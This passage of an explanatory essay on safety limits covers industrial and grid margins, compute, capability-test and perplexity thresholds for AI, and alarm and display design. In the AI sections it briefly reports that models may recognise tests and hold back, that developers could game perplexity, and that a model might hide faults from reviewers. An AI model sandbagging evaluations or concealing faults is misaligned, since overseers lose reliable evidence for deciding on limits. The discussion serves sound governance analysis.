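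Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common* describes how such limits usually fit together. A process might normally run at between 100 and 120°C. Outside that range, operators or the control system try to bring it back, and they usually have some margin to do so before the temperature reaches the safe limit. Some plants have a further buffer between the safe limit and the worst consequences, but many have none, and harm is possible as soon as the process passes the limit. A "safe upper limit" of 150°C can therefore leave operators another 20 degrees or no margin at all. They can tell which from the consequences of deviation written next to the number.

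When a power grid exceeds certain safety limits, its operators have a fixed time to bring it back within them. Grid operators in North America identify *interconnection reliability operating limits*, which MRO's *ERO Enterprise Joint IROL Activity Report Evaluates Revised Methods for Establishing IROLs* describes as those whose violation may lead to instability, uncontrolled separation of the network or cascading blackouts. A common example is a limit on the power flowing over a group of transmission lines. Operators set it so that the grid could survive the next failure of a line or power station. Exceeding the limit may do no immediate harm, but if another failure occurs before the flow is back down, that failure can spread.

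Each of these limits has its own maximum time for a violation. *Order Granting Clarification* (2008), from the federal energy regulator FERC, defines this as the longest a violation can last before the risk to the wider grid "becomes greater than acceptable", and it can never exceed 30 minutes. The time is therefore part of the limit and comes from a judgement about risk, much like the time allowed to repair a reactor's pump. FERC also settled that a violation is acceptable only for a limited period after something has failed and while operators are working to end it. Otherwise, a company could plan to overload a line for 29 minutes whenever electricity was expensive.

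A grid's safety boundary changes more than a steel vessel's. Taking one line out for maintenance changes the flow on all the others, so the safe value for each may change too. NERC writes the grid's reliability standards. Its *FAQ for IROL Standard*, which accompanied an early draft of that standard, says that operators must update the list of facilities with such limits as the network and its condition change, and that organisations sharing a facility must have an agreed process.

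### How wide the margin should be

When a margin is too small, people and machines have too little time to respond. Suppose the owner of the invented vessel raises normal operation from 80 to 87 to increase production. Ordinary fluctuations now set off the alarm at 88 all day, so the owner moves the alarm to 91. When a blocked pipe causes a slow rise, the operator now has three minutes between the alarm and the opening of the automatic valve, down from nine. The valve will also open more often when nothing is wrong, because a small fluctuation and a gauge that reads high are enough to reach its setpoint of 92.5. The setpoint hasn't changed, so an inspector who checked only that number would find it correct.

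Too large a margin reduces output. If production is proportional to pressure, running the vessel at 72 instead of 80 cuts production by a tenth. A large margin can also make the limit less credible, especially when several people have each added an allowance without telling the others. For example, the designer takes off 5 units for uncertainty, the instrument engineer takes off 5 more for the same uncertainty, and the manager takes off another 5 to be safe. Workers eventually find that they can exceed the limit without consequence. They may then assume that every limit in the plant has the same padding, even where there is none.

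More accurate measurement can allow some extra output without reducing the real margin. If new electronics cut the second error in the example from 2.0 to 0.5, the combined error falls to about 1.6 and the setpoint can rise from 92.5 to 93.4 with the same protection. American reactor owners do something similar with "measurement uncertainty recapture uprates". They fit more accurate flow meters to measure the reactor's power more precisely, then raise that power, usually by less than 2 per cent. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) lists these uprates among the proceedings that the NRC's new hearing rules treat as simplest.

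The choice of confidence level is harder to settle by engineering. In 2014 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade body, objected to a draft NRC guide that allowed a setpoint to leave at most a 2.5 per cent probability of exceeding the analytical limit. The institute called this incorrect and wanted the NRC to endorse existing industry standards. In the worked example, if errors follow a normal curve and 95 per cent of them are within 2.5 units, a setpoint of 92.5 leaves a 2.5 per cent chance that the signal comes too late. Accepting a 5 per cent chance would allow a setpoint of 92.9. Even this 0.4-unit difference benefits the owner every hour the plant runs, while the extra risk matters only in an accident.

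The NRC is now reconsidering a much wider set of margins. In July 2026 it proposed a rule that would let companies apply for alternatives to existing acceptance criteria, many of which are fixed limits on temperature, pressure or dose. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports the agency's argument that these limits reflect what engineers knew when the NRC wrote them, and quotes its chairman, Ho Nieh, on removing "unnecessary conservatism". The draft analysis in NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* estimates that the whole package, which includes changes to construction permits and licence lengths, would save a net $1.86 billion before discounting.

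On the same day, the NRC proposed replacing the duty to keep radiation exposure "as low as is reasonably achievable" with a framework of more explicit numerical limits. The duty is related to the British one to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Power Magazine reports that officials thought it open-ended and subjective at very low doses. The NRC is therefore offering alternatives to some fixed numbers while relying more heavily on others, and it expects both changes to reduce companies' costs and uncertainty.

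A company has good reason to revise an old limit when a better calculation shows that the boundary is further away. But the calculation narrows only the uncertainty it includes, and the old margin may also have protected against a failure that the analysts overlooked. Before reducing a margin, a company should be able to say what it was for, but often it can't because nobody wrote down the reason.

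### What bad limits leave out

A control-room notice that reads "Do not let the tank exceed 90°C" gives a clear limit, and an operator could follow it for years. Its faults appear only when somebody wants to change the limit or the temperature reaches 91°C.

The notice doesn't explain the figure. A new manager who wants to run the tank at 95°C cannot tell whether the 90°C limit protects the steel, the quality of the product or a pump that the company replaced long ago. The manager may raise a limit that was essential, or the company may keep one that no longer serves a purpose. For reactors, eCFR requires applicants to submit a summary of the reasons for all their specifications except the administrative ones. The summary does not become part of the specifications, so it explains the limits without creating new ones.

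It also doesn't specify what to do. At 91°C the operator could cool the tank, stop the inflow, open a vent or call a supervisor, and doing two of these together might make matters worse. The operator then has to work out a response when there is the least time to think, and will be tempted to wait and see whether the temperature falls by itself.

The notice would also need to give a deadline for the action. "Restore the temperature promptly" might mean ten minutes to one shift and two days to another. Parts of the nuclear regulation have this weakness. For example, operators of a reprocessing plant must repair a faulty alarm or protective device "promptly", although in the meantime they must keep the process within its settings or shut down the affected part. A 30-minute limit leaves a grid operator less to interpret, and an investigator can check the log afterwards to see whether the operator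 met it. Such deadlines are separate from special permission to stay outside a limit, for which reactor owners need a waiver.

Finally, nobody is responsible for the notice, so nobody has to check whether 90 is still right if a contractor fits a new heater, or find out why if the tank spends every summer afternoon at 92. The NRC's newer licensing framework deals with part of this in eCFR's *Maintaining capabilities and availability of structures, systems, and components*. A company must identify who has the authority to change the plant's configuration, and every part of the plant's organisation affected by a change must receive formal notice of it and approve it. Such a rule would at least have made the managers whose separate decisions affected the *Herald of Free Enterprise* tell one another what they were changing.

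## Choosing what to measure when the limit is on AI

An engineer who sets a limit for a steel vessel knows that too much pressure will burst it. Nobody has found an equivalent quantity for AI. The harm a model does depends on what it can do, what it tends to do and who is using it, and no instrument measures any of these directly. Like reactor operators, who infer the state of the fuel from the cooling water, developers and governments need a substitute measure. They have considered the computing power used to train a model, its results on tests of dangerous abilities, how well it predicts text, and how its ability compares with that of people.

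Five questions help in choosing between measures. Can the developer get a reading before the model crosses the limit? Does the reading rise and fall with the harm? How easily could the developer or the model distort it? Does the same reading mean the same thing at different companies? Does the reading come early enough for anyone to act on it?

### Training compute

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts its training data well. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, often counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each *token*, the word or piece of a word that a model reads and writes. A model with 300 billion parameters trained on 6 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^12) operations, or 1.08 ×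 10^25.

That is just over the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is capable enough to pose a systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties. Anthropic (2026) used the same figure in a June 2026 proposal written mainly for the American federal government. Its rules would cover a company that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and also either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A university that trained one very large model would be exempt, as would a company with $400 million in revenue and a $900 million research budget, however dangerous its model. Both schemes use the figure to determine who must test and report, and a developer that accepts those duties may exceed it.

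A company can easily calculate how much compute a training run will use before it starts. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run will reach 10^25 operations after about 29 days. An inspector could check the company's figure against the number of chips and the electricity bill. An operation is also much the same at every company, although developers would need to agree on whether to count failed runs and the work of generating training data.

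The weakness of a compute threshold is that it measures how much computation went into training a model, while harm depends on what the model can do. Suppose that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 10^25 operations today will take about 1.25 × 10^24 in three years, an eighth of the threshold, and be just as dangerous. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes a staff member of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, who thinks a very large part of the current acceleration in AI research comes from efficiency gains of this sort. Anthropic accepts that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall. It suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, and wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year. Lowering the figure at each review would keep pace with better algorithms, but also bring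 in more and more developers whose models are harmless.

### Capability thresholds

Developers set a capability threshold by starting from the harm they want to prevent. Anthropic built its first safety framework, in 2023, on "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model's knowledge of biology could help somebody create a weapon, stronger safeguards had to be in place. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) write in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that the thresholds of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta address sophisticated cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and models that copy themselves without human oversight. Anthropic's 2026 proposal also lists automated research and development, because AI systems that do research could speed up the other dangers.

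In the cyber tests that Newman and colleagues describe, Google looked for whether a model could help significantly with high-impact attacks, enough to cut the attacker's overall costs or resources by a factor of ten or more. This measure is much closer to the harm than a count of operations, but nobody can observe it directly, because testers cannot attack a real bank to see how much they save. They can give the model practice networks to break into. If a team needs 100 hours to break into one without the model and 20 hours with it, the model cuts the time by a factor of five. Somebody then has to judge whether the saving would be larger for less skilled attackers, against better defences or with next year's tools. Google also has an early-warning alert, which works like the alarm on a pressure vessel, and the company reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had triggered it.

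For biological weapons, it is hard to judge the overall risk from tests of separate steps. Newman and colleagues quote Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 substantially increased risk in "certain parts" of the process of acquiring such a weapon. If the process has five steps and a model makes three of them easy, the other two may still stop most people, or anyone with a laboratory may be able to manage them. The test results don't show which is true, so whoever assigns the model to a level needs a view about where real attackers get stuck.

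A model's ability to do AI research is even harder to test. A threshold might be that a model can do a research engineer's job without help, but an afternoon's test cannot include the months of work, false starts and changes of plan that make up the job. A mistake here also loses the developer more time than a mistake elsewhere, because if the model can speed up the research that produces its successor, the developer will reach the next threshold sooner than planned.

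Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, treated all this as a problem familiar from the social sciences, where researchers use data they can observe to estimate something they cannot. Such an estimate needs validity, meaning that it reflects what it is supposed to reflect, and reliability, meaning that repeated measurements agree. Kasirzadeh found that the first version of Anthropic's framework described its levels in open-ended terms and gave no rigorous justification for its numerical thresholds. The framework also lacked ways to hold the company accountable for wrongly placing a dangerous model below a level. Assessing each model alone can also miss the danger that several models used together might cause a catastrophe.

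Even a good test is likely to underestimate what a model can do. Suppose a company sets its threshold at 60 per cent on a set of hacking tasks and its new model scores 45, apparently leaving a margin of 15 points. Outside testers then give the model better tools and more attempts, and it scores 58, so the real margin was at most two points. The error is mostly in this direction because testers can easily miss an ability that a model has, whereas a model can hardly show one that it lacks unless it has memorised the answers. The safety margin therefore needs to cover the full likely error.

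The allowance also has to cover improvements made after the test. According to Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, early training gives a model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the *harness* (the software that connects the model to tools and tasks) lets it apply what it knows. A better harness can make a model more capable without changing its parameters, so a test done in spring may not describe the system customers use in autumn.

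The error gets worse when a model can tell it is being tested, because it may hold back or behave better than it would in ordinary use. Repeating the test does not remove this error. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to become more aware of evaluation and training, and current methods of auditing them to degrade further. If he is right, the error will be largest in the most capable models, which are closest to the threshold.

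A developer can get round an unreliable test by using a cruder trigger. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, rather than rely on its other assessments alone. "Clearly more capable" is vague, but it lets the company investigate a model without first proving that it has reached a particular level of danger.

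### How perplexity works

Pachocki has proposed a measure that needs no exam. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text and code. The result is called a base model, and *log-perplexity* measures how well it predicts. As Raschka explains, a tester gives the model a passage, takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next, and averages the results.

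Suppose the model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.4 to the next three tokens in a line of code. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.92, and their average is 1.00. *Perplexity* itself is e raised to that average, here about 2.7, so the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a model that was always certain and right would score 0 on the logarithmic scale.

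A developer can calculate log-perplexity for any saved copy of a model during pretraining. The tester reads it from the model's probabilities, so the result doesn't depend on finding the right question to bring out a hidden skill. Log-perplexity also reflects better algorithms, which compute does not. If a company finds a way to train an equally good predictor with half the operations, the compute figure falls but the log-perplexity stays the same.

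### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

Companies usually keep such scores secret, but *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's on 22 November 2026. Pachocki argued that prompting, fine-tuning and other techniques mostly make use of intelligence that comes from training a better predictor, so the score shows where AI is going.

According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the scores are log-perplexities on a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, kept out of training. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could make good use of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw large jumps in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began to resolve open mathematical problems.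 The differences look small because the scale is logarithmic. A model that scores 0.99 gives the correct token a geometric mean probability of 37 per cent, and one that scores 0.76 gives it 47 per cent.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between about 0.68 and 0.70, where the typical probability reaches one half. He doesn't know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them. He proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay behind each one until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

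He wants this soon because he thinks AI could help produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, faster than monitoring is likely to improve. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he named no first limit and no date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds, citing Reuters, that he did not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it.

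Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track and to build limits around, and asked other companies to publish their scores. Almost immediately, Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's permission, and reported 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Thezvi also wants Anthropic's scores, but points out that the company recently sold shares to the public and is in a legally required quiet period until 14 December, which may make releasing them risky.

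### Objections to a perplexity limit

Microsoft could make its comparison because its model and OpenAI's use the same *tokenizer*, the program that cuts text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word, which lowers their score on each token. For example, two models might each give a word a probability of 0.25. If one model treats the word as a single token, the word scores 1.39. If the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5, its average score per token is 0.69, although both models predict the word equally well. Under a fixed limit, Anthropic would appear much closer to the limit than it is.

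OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment is not hard. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggested dividing the total by the length of the text in bytes, which would give both models in the example the same score. Choosing the text is harder. In a list of caveats reproduced in Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledges that developers use different evaluation data and train on different mixtures. OpenAI's private code can't be the test text for everybody, and if OpenAI published it, other companies' models would soon be trained on it. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that using code also distorts OpenAI's own curve, since recent models were trained on more code.

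A perplexity limit would also miss capabilities gained after pretraining. Pachocki also cautions that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models drastically more capable but leaves their perplexity unchanged. Thezvi reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. On that reading, if the industry had agreed in 2023 to go no further than GPT-4's score, the limit would have permitted nearly all of the progress OpenAI made up to late 2025.

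Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would have continued under a cap on perplexity. The study used 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a line that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability, from its release date and the log-perplexity of its base model. Among models with equal perplexity, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models as a group. A cap on perplexity would therefore have left 52 per cent of the progress in place (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured perplexity on web text instead of code, which counts against Ord's suspicion, at least for these models.

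Ivanov is unsure whether the figure holds for the most advanced companies' models. The figure comes from a period when developers were free to improve pretraining. Under a cap they would move their money and staff to the methods still open to them, so the remaining progress could well be faster than 52 per cent. Rasmussen's model would predict this shift towards work the limit doesn't cover.

Companies normally want a low perplexity, but under a limit they might game the test by making their models look worse than they are. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, but could be excellent in every other way. A more subtle method would be to leave the kind of code used in the test out of the training data. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks developers could easily raise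 their models' perplexity with only trivial damage to the abilities they care about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy on a known dataset, but thinks most other plausible metrics are easier to game. Secret and varied test sets would help if someone other than the developer ran the test.

Nobody knows how much harm to expect from a model with a given score. Google DeepMind researchers have pointed out, according to PYMNTS, that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate. Pachocki says that it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which score, so the window of 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation from a handful of earlier models. Some of what comes next in a file is unpredictable even in principle, so the score has a floor above 0, and Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger leaps in ability near that floor. Nobody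 knows where the floor is, but if it were 0.60, going from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error, and going from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of what was left. A margin of 0.05 would then correspond to twice as much ability at the lower score as at the higher one.

Stein-Perlman objects to any limit on the models a company may train, whatever the measure, because researchers would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit held. Those discoveries would all take effect when it was lifted, or when a rival stole them. He would rather cap the computing power that developers may use. That brings back the problem of efficiency, but unlike a limit on finished models, a cap on all of a company's computing would at least slow the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

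### Limits relative to human ability

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", where superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans. It gave a broader reason for limits, arguing that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it was vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as people gain confidence in safety techniques and as human capabilities grow. OpenAI also wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. It regards perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for setting these thresholds. It thinks the criteria for passing the first should focus on *monitorability*, or how well people can follow what a model is doing and why.

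A limit set relative to people needs tasks that both people and models do, with results on the same scale. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", but unlike an IQ score, perplexity doesn't include a comparison with people. A tester could ask programmers to guess the next token in a file and work out their score, but the result would show little, because guessing tokens isn't part of their work and someone who did it badly might still write excellent software.

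A limit defined by human ability also needs a decision about which people to compare the model with. If a typical graduate solves 20 per cent of a set of research problems, a specialist 60 per cent and a team of specialists 85 per cent, a model that solves 70 per cent is well above the graduate, slightly above the specialist and below the team. One overall score would not be enough either, because a model can be far better than any specialist at finding software flaws and worse than a graduate at planning an experiment, and the average would hide the dangerous ability. Speed and the number of copies also matter, because a company can run thousands of copies of a model day and night, and together they may accomplish what no single engineer could, even if each copy is no better than an engineer.

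If people in the comparison group may use AI tools, their scores will rise with every new model, and the limit will rise too. This would create the same moving baseline that lets marginal risk accumulate from one release to the next. Testing people without AI would keep the baseline fixed, but it would ignore the fact that people with good tools can supervise a stronger model than people without them.

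Given OpenAI's worry about control, a more direct measure would be how well people can check a model's work. Testers could plant 100 known faults in the current model's work and count how many the reviewers find using their normal monitoring tools. If reviewers find 90 in the current model's work but only 60 in its successor's, supervision is failing, whatever the two models score on other tests. Developers could agree not to let the count fall below, say, 80. The test would overstate the reviewers' ability if a model that wanted to hide something did so better than the testers hid their faults, so the minimum would need a generous margin. But the test would allow a limit to rise for the reason OpenAI gives, that people had become better at keeping control.

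### Combining the measures

| Measure | Readable before the limit is crossed? | Tracks harm? | Hard to game? | Comparable across developers? | Leaves time to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, before training begins | Weakly, and less as algorithms improve | Fairly, because chips and electricity leave evidence | Yes, with agreed counting rules | Yes, usually weeks or more |
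| Capability tests | Only with frequent testing during training | Most closely, but through expert judgement | No, if models recognise tests or testers miss abilities | Poorly, while companies use different tests and levels | Little, without an early-warning alert |
| Perplexity | Yes, throughout pretraining | Partly, since it misses later gains | Disputed | Only with shared test data and an adjustment for tokenizers | Some, though nobody knows which ability appears at which score |
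| Ability relative to people | Not until somebody defines the scale | Closely, if it measures how well people can supervise | Unknown | Not yet | Unknown |

The measures have different weaknesses, so a developer could layer them, as a plant does with its alarm, automatic valve and safety limit. Compute is easy to check and works well for deciding which companies the rules should cover. Perplexity can serve as the alarm during pretraining, a signal to stop and run the slower capability tests before going on. The developer would then use those tests, along with tests of supervision, to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Perplexity does not measure capability gained after pretraining, so the developer would have to repeat the capability tests after each major round of further training and each important change to the harness.

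Companies could start on this before they agree on a common scale. Thezvi argues that the path of scores within one family of models matters most at first, which a company can track with its own tokenizer and test data. For example, it could promise to run its full set of capability tests every time its log-perplexity falls by 0.03. A company going from 0.80 to 0.68 would then stop to test four times, and it could shorten the steps if each one brought more new ability than the last.

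## Showing operators how close they are to the limit

An operator who sees that a tank is at 84°C also needs to know that the limit is 90°C, how fast the temperature is rising and what to do about it. If it is rising by a tenth of a degree a minute, the operator has an hour to find the cause, but at two degrees a minute the operator has only three minutes and may need to stop the inflow at once. Rasmussen wanted something similar for managers, an index of the plant's current level of safety.

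### The airspeed display

An aircraft's airspeed display puts most of this information in one place. Many small aircraft have a round dial with a green arc for normal speeds, a yellow arc for speeds that are safe only in smooth air, and a red line at the highest permitted speed. A modern airliner has a vertical scale on a screen, with the current speed in a box at its centre. An amber band towards the slow end marks speeds that leave too little room to manoeuvre, and a red band below it marks speeds close to a stall, when the wings stop producing enough lift. An arrow runs from the current speed to the speed the aircraft will reach in about ten seconds if the trend continues.

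Suppose an airliner is flying at 140 knots, the amber band starts at 130 and the speed is falling by 2 knots a second. The figure of 140 looks normal, but the tip of the arrow is at 120, well inside the amber band, so the pilot can add power before the speed drops into the band.

The computer also moves the bands as the stall speed changes, unlike the fixed markings on a painted dial. In a level turn, the wings have to produce more lift than the aircraft's weight, so the stall comes at a higher speed. An aircraft that stalls at 100 knots in straight and level flight stalls at about 107 knots in a level turn banked at 30 degrees (100 divided by the square root of the cosine of the bank angle).

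The display doesn't show pilots what action to take, so they learn that in training. On many airliners, the control column also shakes shortly before a stall, as a cue to lower the nose and add power.

Even a good display helps only if operators watch it. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), a paper by eye doctors and three members of Lufthansa's flight safety department, describes the crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013. The pilots relied on the automatic throttle to hold their speed and did not realise that they had set it up wrongly. The aircraft became too slow to keep flying, although its speed was on the screens in front of them. Airlines can give pilots a reason to look by requiring them to record their altitude, fuel and time to destination at regular intervals and compare the figures with the flight plan.

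### Drawing the plant's constraints on the screen

Designers of an airspeed display know in advance that flying too slowly is dangerous, but in a large plant some of the worst trouble comes from faults that nobody thought of. In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) divided events into those that operators meet often, rare ones that designers have prepared for, and those that neither group has foreseen. Control room designers usually picked a set of possible faults and worked out what an operator would need to see to diagnose each one. This method leaves out the unforeseen faults, which Vicente and Rasmussen considered the main cause of life-threatening accidents.

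They proposed showing operators the relationships that hold whenever the plant is working properly. These relationships come from the laws of physics and the way engineers built the plant. A fault breaks at least one of them, even if no one predicted that fault.

For example, suppose 10 litres of water a second flow into a tank and 8 flow out, so the level should be rising, but it stays steady. A conventional screen shows a diagram of the pipes with a number beside each instrument. All three readings may be within their normal ranges, so no alarm sounds, and the operator will notice the problem only by subtracting one flow from the other and checking the result against the change in level. An *ecological interface* could draw the two flows as bars joined by a line, whose slope shows how fast the level should be changing, next to a pointer that shows how fast it is changing. If the line slopes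 but the pointer reads zero, either 2 litres a second are going somewhere they shouldn't or an instrument is wrong.

To find such relationships, the designer describes the plant at several levels. Vicente and Rasmussen used five for industrial processes: the plant's purpose, the flows of mass and energy, functions such as cooling, the individual components, and their location and appearance. An operator who sees that mass is being lost can trace the loss down through the levels to the pump or valve responsible. The screen should also let people handle routine work by eye and habit, and support careful reasoning when something unusual happens.

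Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, tested the idea with six licensed crews from a working nuclear plant. The crews used a full simulator of a reactor identical to their own. Each crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator, but the new displays covered only the turbine side, so the results concern the turbine operators. All of them used three kinds of screen, in a balanced order:

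- computer versions of the plant's original wall panels
- an improved version of those diagrams, with some graphics and small trend charts
- ecological displays

The alarms were the same in every condition. Written procedures were enough to deal with the faults in three of the six scenarios, but not in the other three. Each scenario had one phase before the first alarm and one after it. Plant experts had listed the desired actions in advance, and an expert watching the crews awarded up to three points for each action.

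The ecological displays helped markedly when operators were monitoring for unanticipated events, when neither an alarm nor a procedure could help them. The displays made no difference on the other tasks, although Lau and colleagues had expected a broader benefit, especially in solving unfamiliar problems. With only six crews, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm on those tasks. The expert could presumably see which screens the operators were using, which may have influenced the scores.

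*Integrated System Design* lists other controlled experiments that favour ecological displays, in fields including neonatal intensive care, aviation and military command. But showing constraints on a screen can also make performance worse, as it did with an early ecological display for anaesthetists described in *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine*. Three people using the new display missed a simulated loss of blood that everyone in the control group recognised. Eight participants stopped using the ordinary monitor. Eye tracking showed that participants had little interest in some parts of the display, such as temperature, and the designers removed these and rearranged the rest.

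### Alarms and alarm floods

Alarms are for moments when nobody is looking at the right part of the screen. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says every alarm should have a defined response and sound early enough for the operator to respond before the situation gets worse. By this standard, a message that requires no action should not be an alarm. HPOG's *Alarm handling* also raises the question of whether an alarm is prompting an operator to do something that a machine should do.

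The best-known guide to the subject is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), now in its fourth edition and known to engineers as EEMUA 191. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines targets from the third edition with those of the American standard ISA-18.2. Under these targets, an operator in steady operation should get about one alarm every ten minutes, because it takes roughly that long to assess the problem, correct it and see the reading recover. There should be no more than ten alarms in any ten minutes. Above that rate the operator is in an *alarm flood*, which lasts until the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Floods should take up less than 1 per cent of the time, or about seven hours a month. About 80 per cent of alarms should have low priority and only 5 per cent high priority, because operators can't pick out the urgent alarms if every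 alarm is marked urgent.

Observations of operators give some support to the limit of ten alarms in ten minutes. Reising and Montgomery (2005), in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, cite an analysis of video recordings of operators handling simulated upsets, which estimated that each alarm takes an average of 49 seconds of work. If people should be busy for no more than 80 per cent of the available time, as earlier research on workload suggested, each alarm needs about 61 seconds.

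At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994, operators faced large numbers of alarms for five hours before an explosion. An electrical storm had upset the plant, and a valve was stuck shut although the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel that could not drain until it reached the flare pipework, where a pipe broke. In the last 11 minutes, according to HSE's information sheet *Better alarm handling*, the two operators had 275 alarms to deal with, or 25 a minute between them. That is about twelve times what Reising and Montgomery's estimate would allow.

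HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also criticises the control-room screens for not giving an overview of the process, and criticises the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. An ecological display might have helped, because a vessel with liquid going in and none coming out breaks the basic constraint that inflow and outflow should balance. The report recommends overview screens that include such balances where appropriate.

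A decade later, few plants could meet the limit for upsets. Reising and Montgomery collected data from 37 operator consoles in refineries and petrochemical plants. About a third met the target for normal operation, but only two came close to staying under ten alarms in every ten minutes, and those two may have had no serious upset. Twenty-four consoles had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100 alarms. The companies acknowledged that their better consoles were over-represented, so the industry was probably doing worse.

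Removing a few faulty alarms that sound constantly can lower the everyday alarm rate. It does much less for a flood, in which a single fault may set off hundreds of valid alarms. If a pump stops, for example, the low-flow alarm on every pipe downstream will sound. Reising and Montgomery therefore thought that plants would need alarm systems that change with the state of the process. Such a system could signal the stopped pump and suppress the resulting low-flow alarms.

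### Why most alarms can be false

Even a fairly accurate alarm can give mostly false warnings if the event it detects is rare. Suppose a hospital monitors patients for 1,000 patient-days (one patient monitored for one day is one patient-day), and a patient seriously deteriorates on 10 of them. The alarm detects 90 per cent of real deteriorations (its *sensitivity*) and stays silent on 95 per cent of the other days (its *specificity*).

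In 1,000 patient-days with 10 deteriorations, the alarm catches 9 of them. It also sounds on 5 per cent of the other 990 patient-days, which gives about 50 false alarms. Only 9 of about 59 alarms, or 15 per cent, are true. On a ward with sicker patients, where 100 of the 1,000 patient-days involve a deterioration, the same alarm would give 90 true alarms and 45 false ones, so two-thirds would be true.

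The hospital could reduce false alarms by making the alarm less sensitive. If a higher setpoint cut sensitivity to 70 per cent and raised specificity to 99 per cent, there would be 7 true alarms and about 10 false ones. Staff would find the alarm much more believable, but it would miss three patients instead of one. The better setting depends on how much work each false alarm causes. On a 30-bed ward, 1,000 patient-days take about a month, so the original setting produces only two alarms a day. If each one takes a nurse five minutes, the ward can probably handle them, but staff could not keep up if the alarm rechecked every patient each minute with the same error rate.

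### Early-warning scores in hospitals

British hospitals use a score called NEWS2, which the Royal College of Physicians published in 2017, to decide when a patient needs help. A nurse records breathing rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and level of consciousness, and gives each one 0 to 3 points according to how far it is from normal. A patient who is receiving extra oxygen gets 2 more points. The total decides what happens next:

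| Score | Minimum frequency of checks | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every 12 hours | Continue routine checks |
| 1 to 4 | Every 4 to 6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to call for help |
| 3 for any single measurement | Every hour | The nurse informs the medical team, which reviews the patient |
| 5 or 6 | Every hour | The nurse informs the medical team immediately, and a clinician trained in acute illness makes an urgent assessment |
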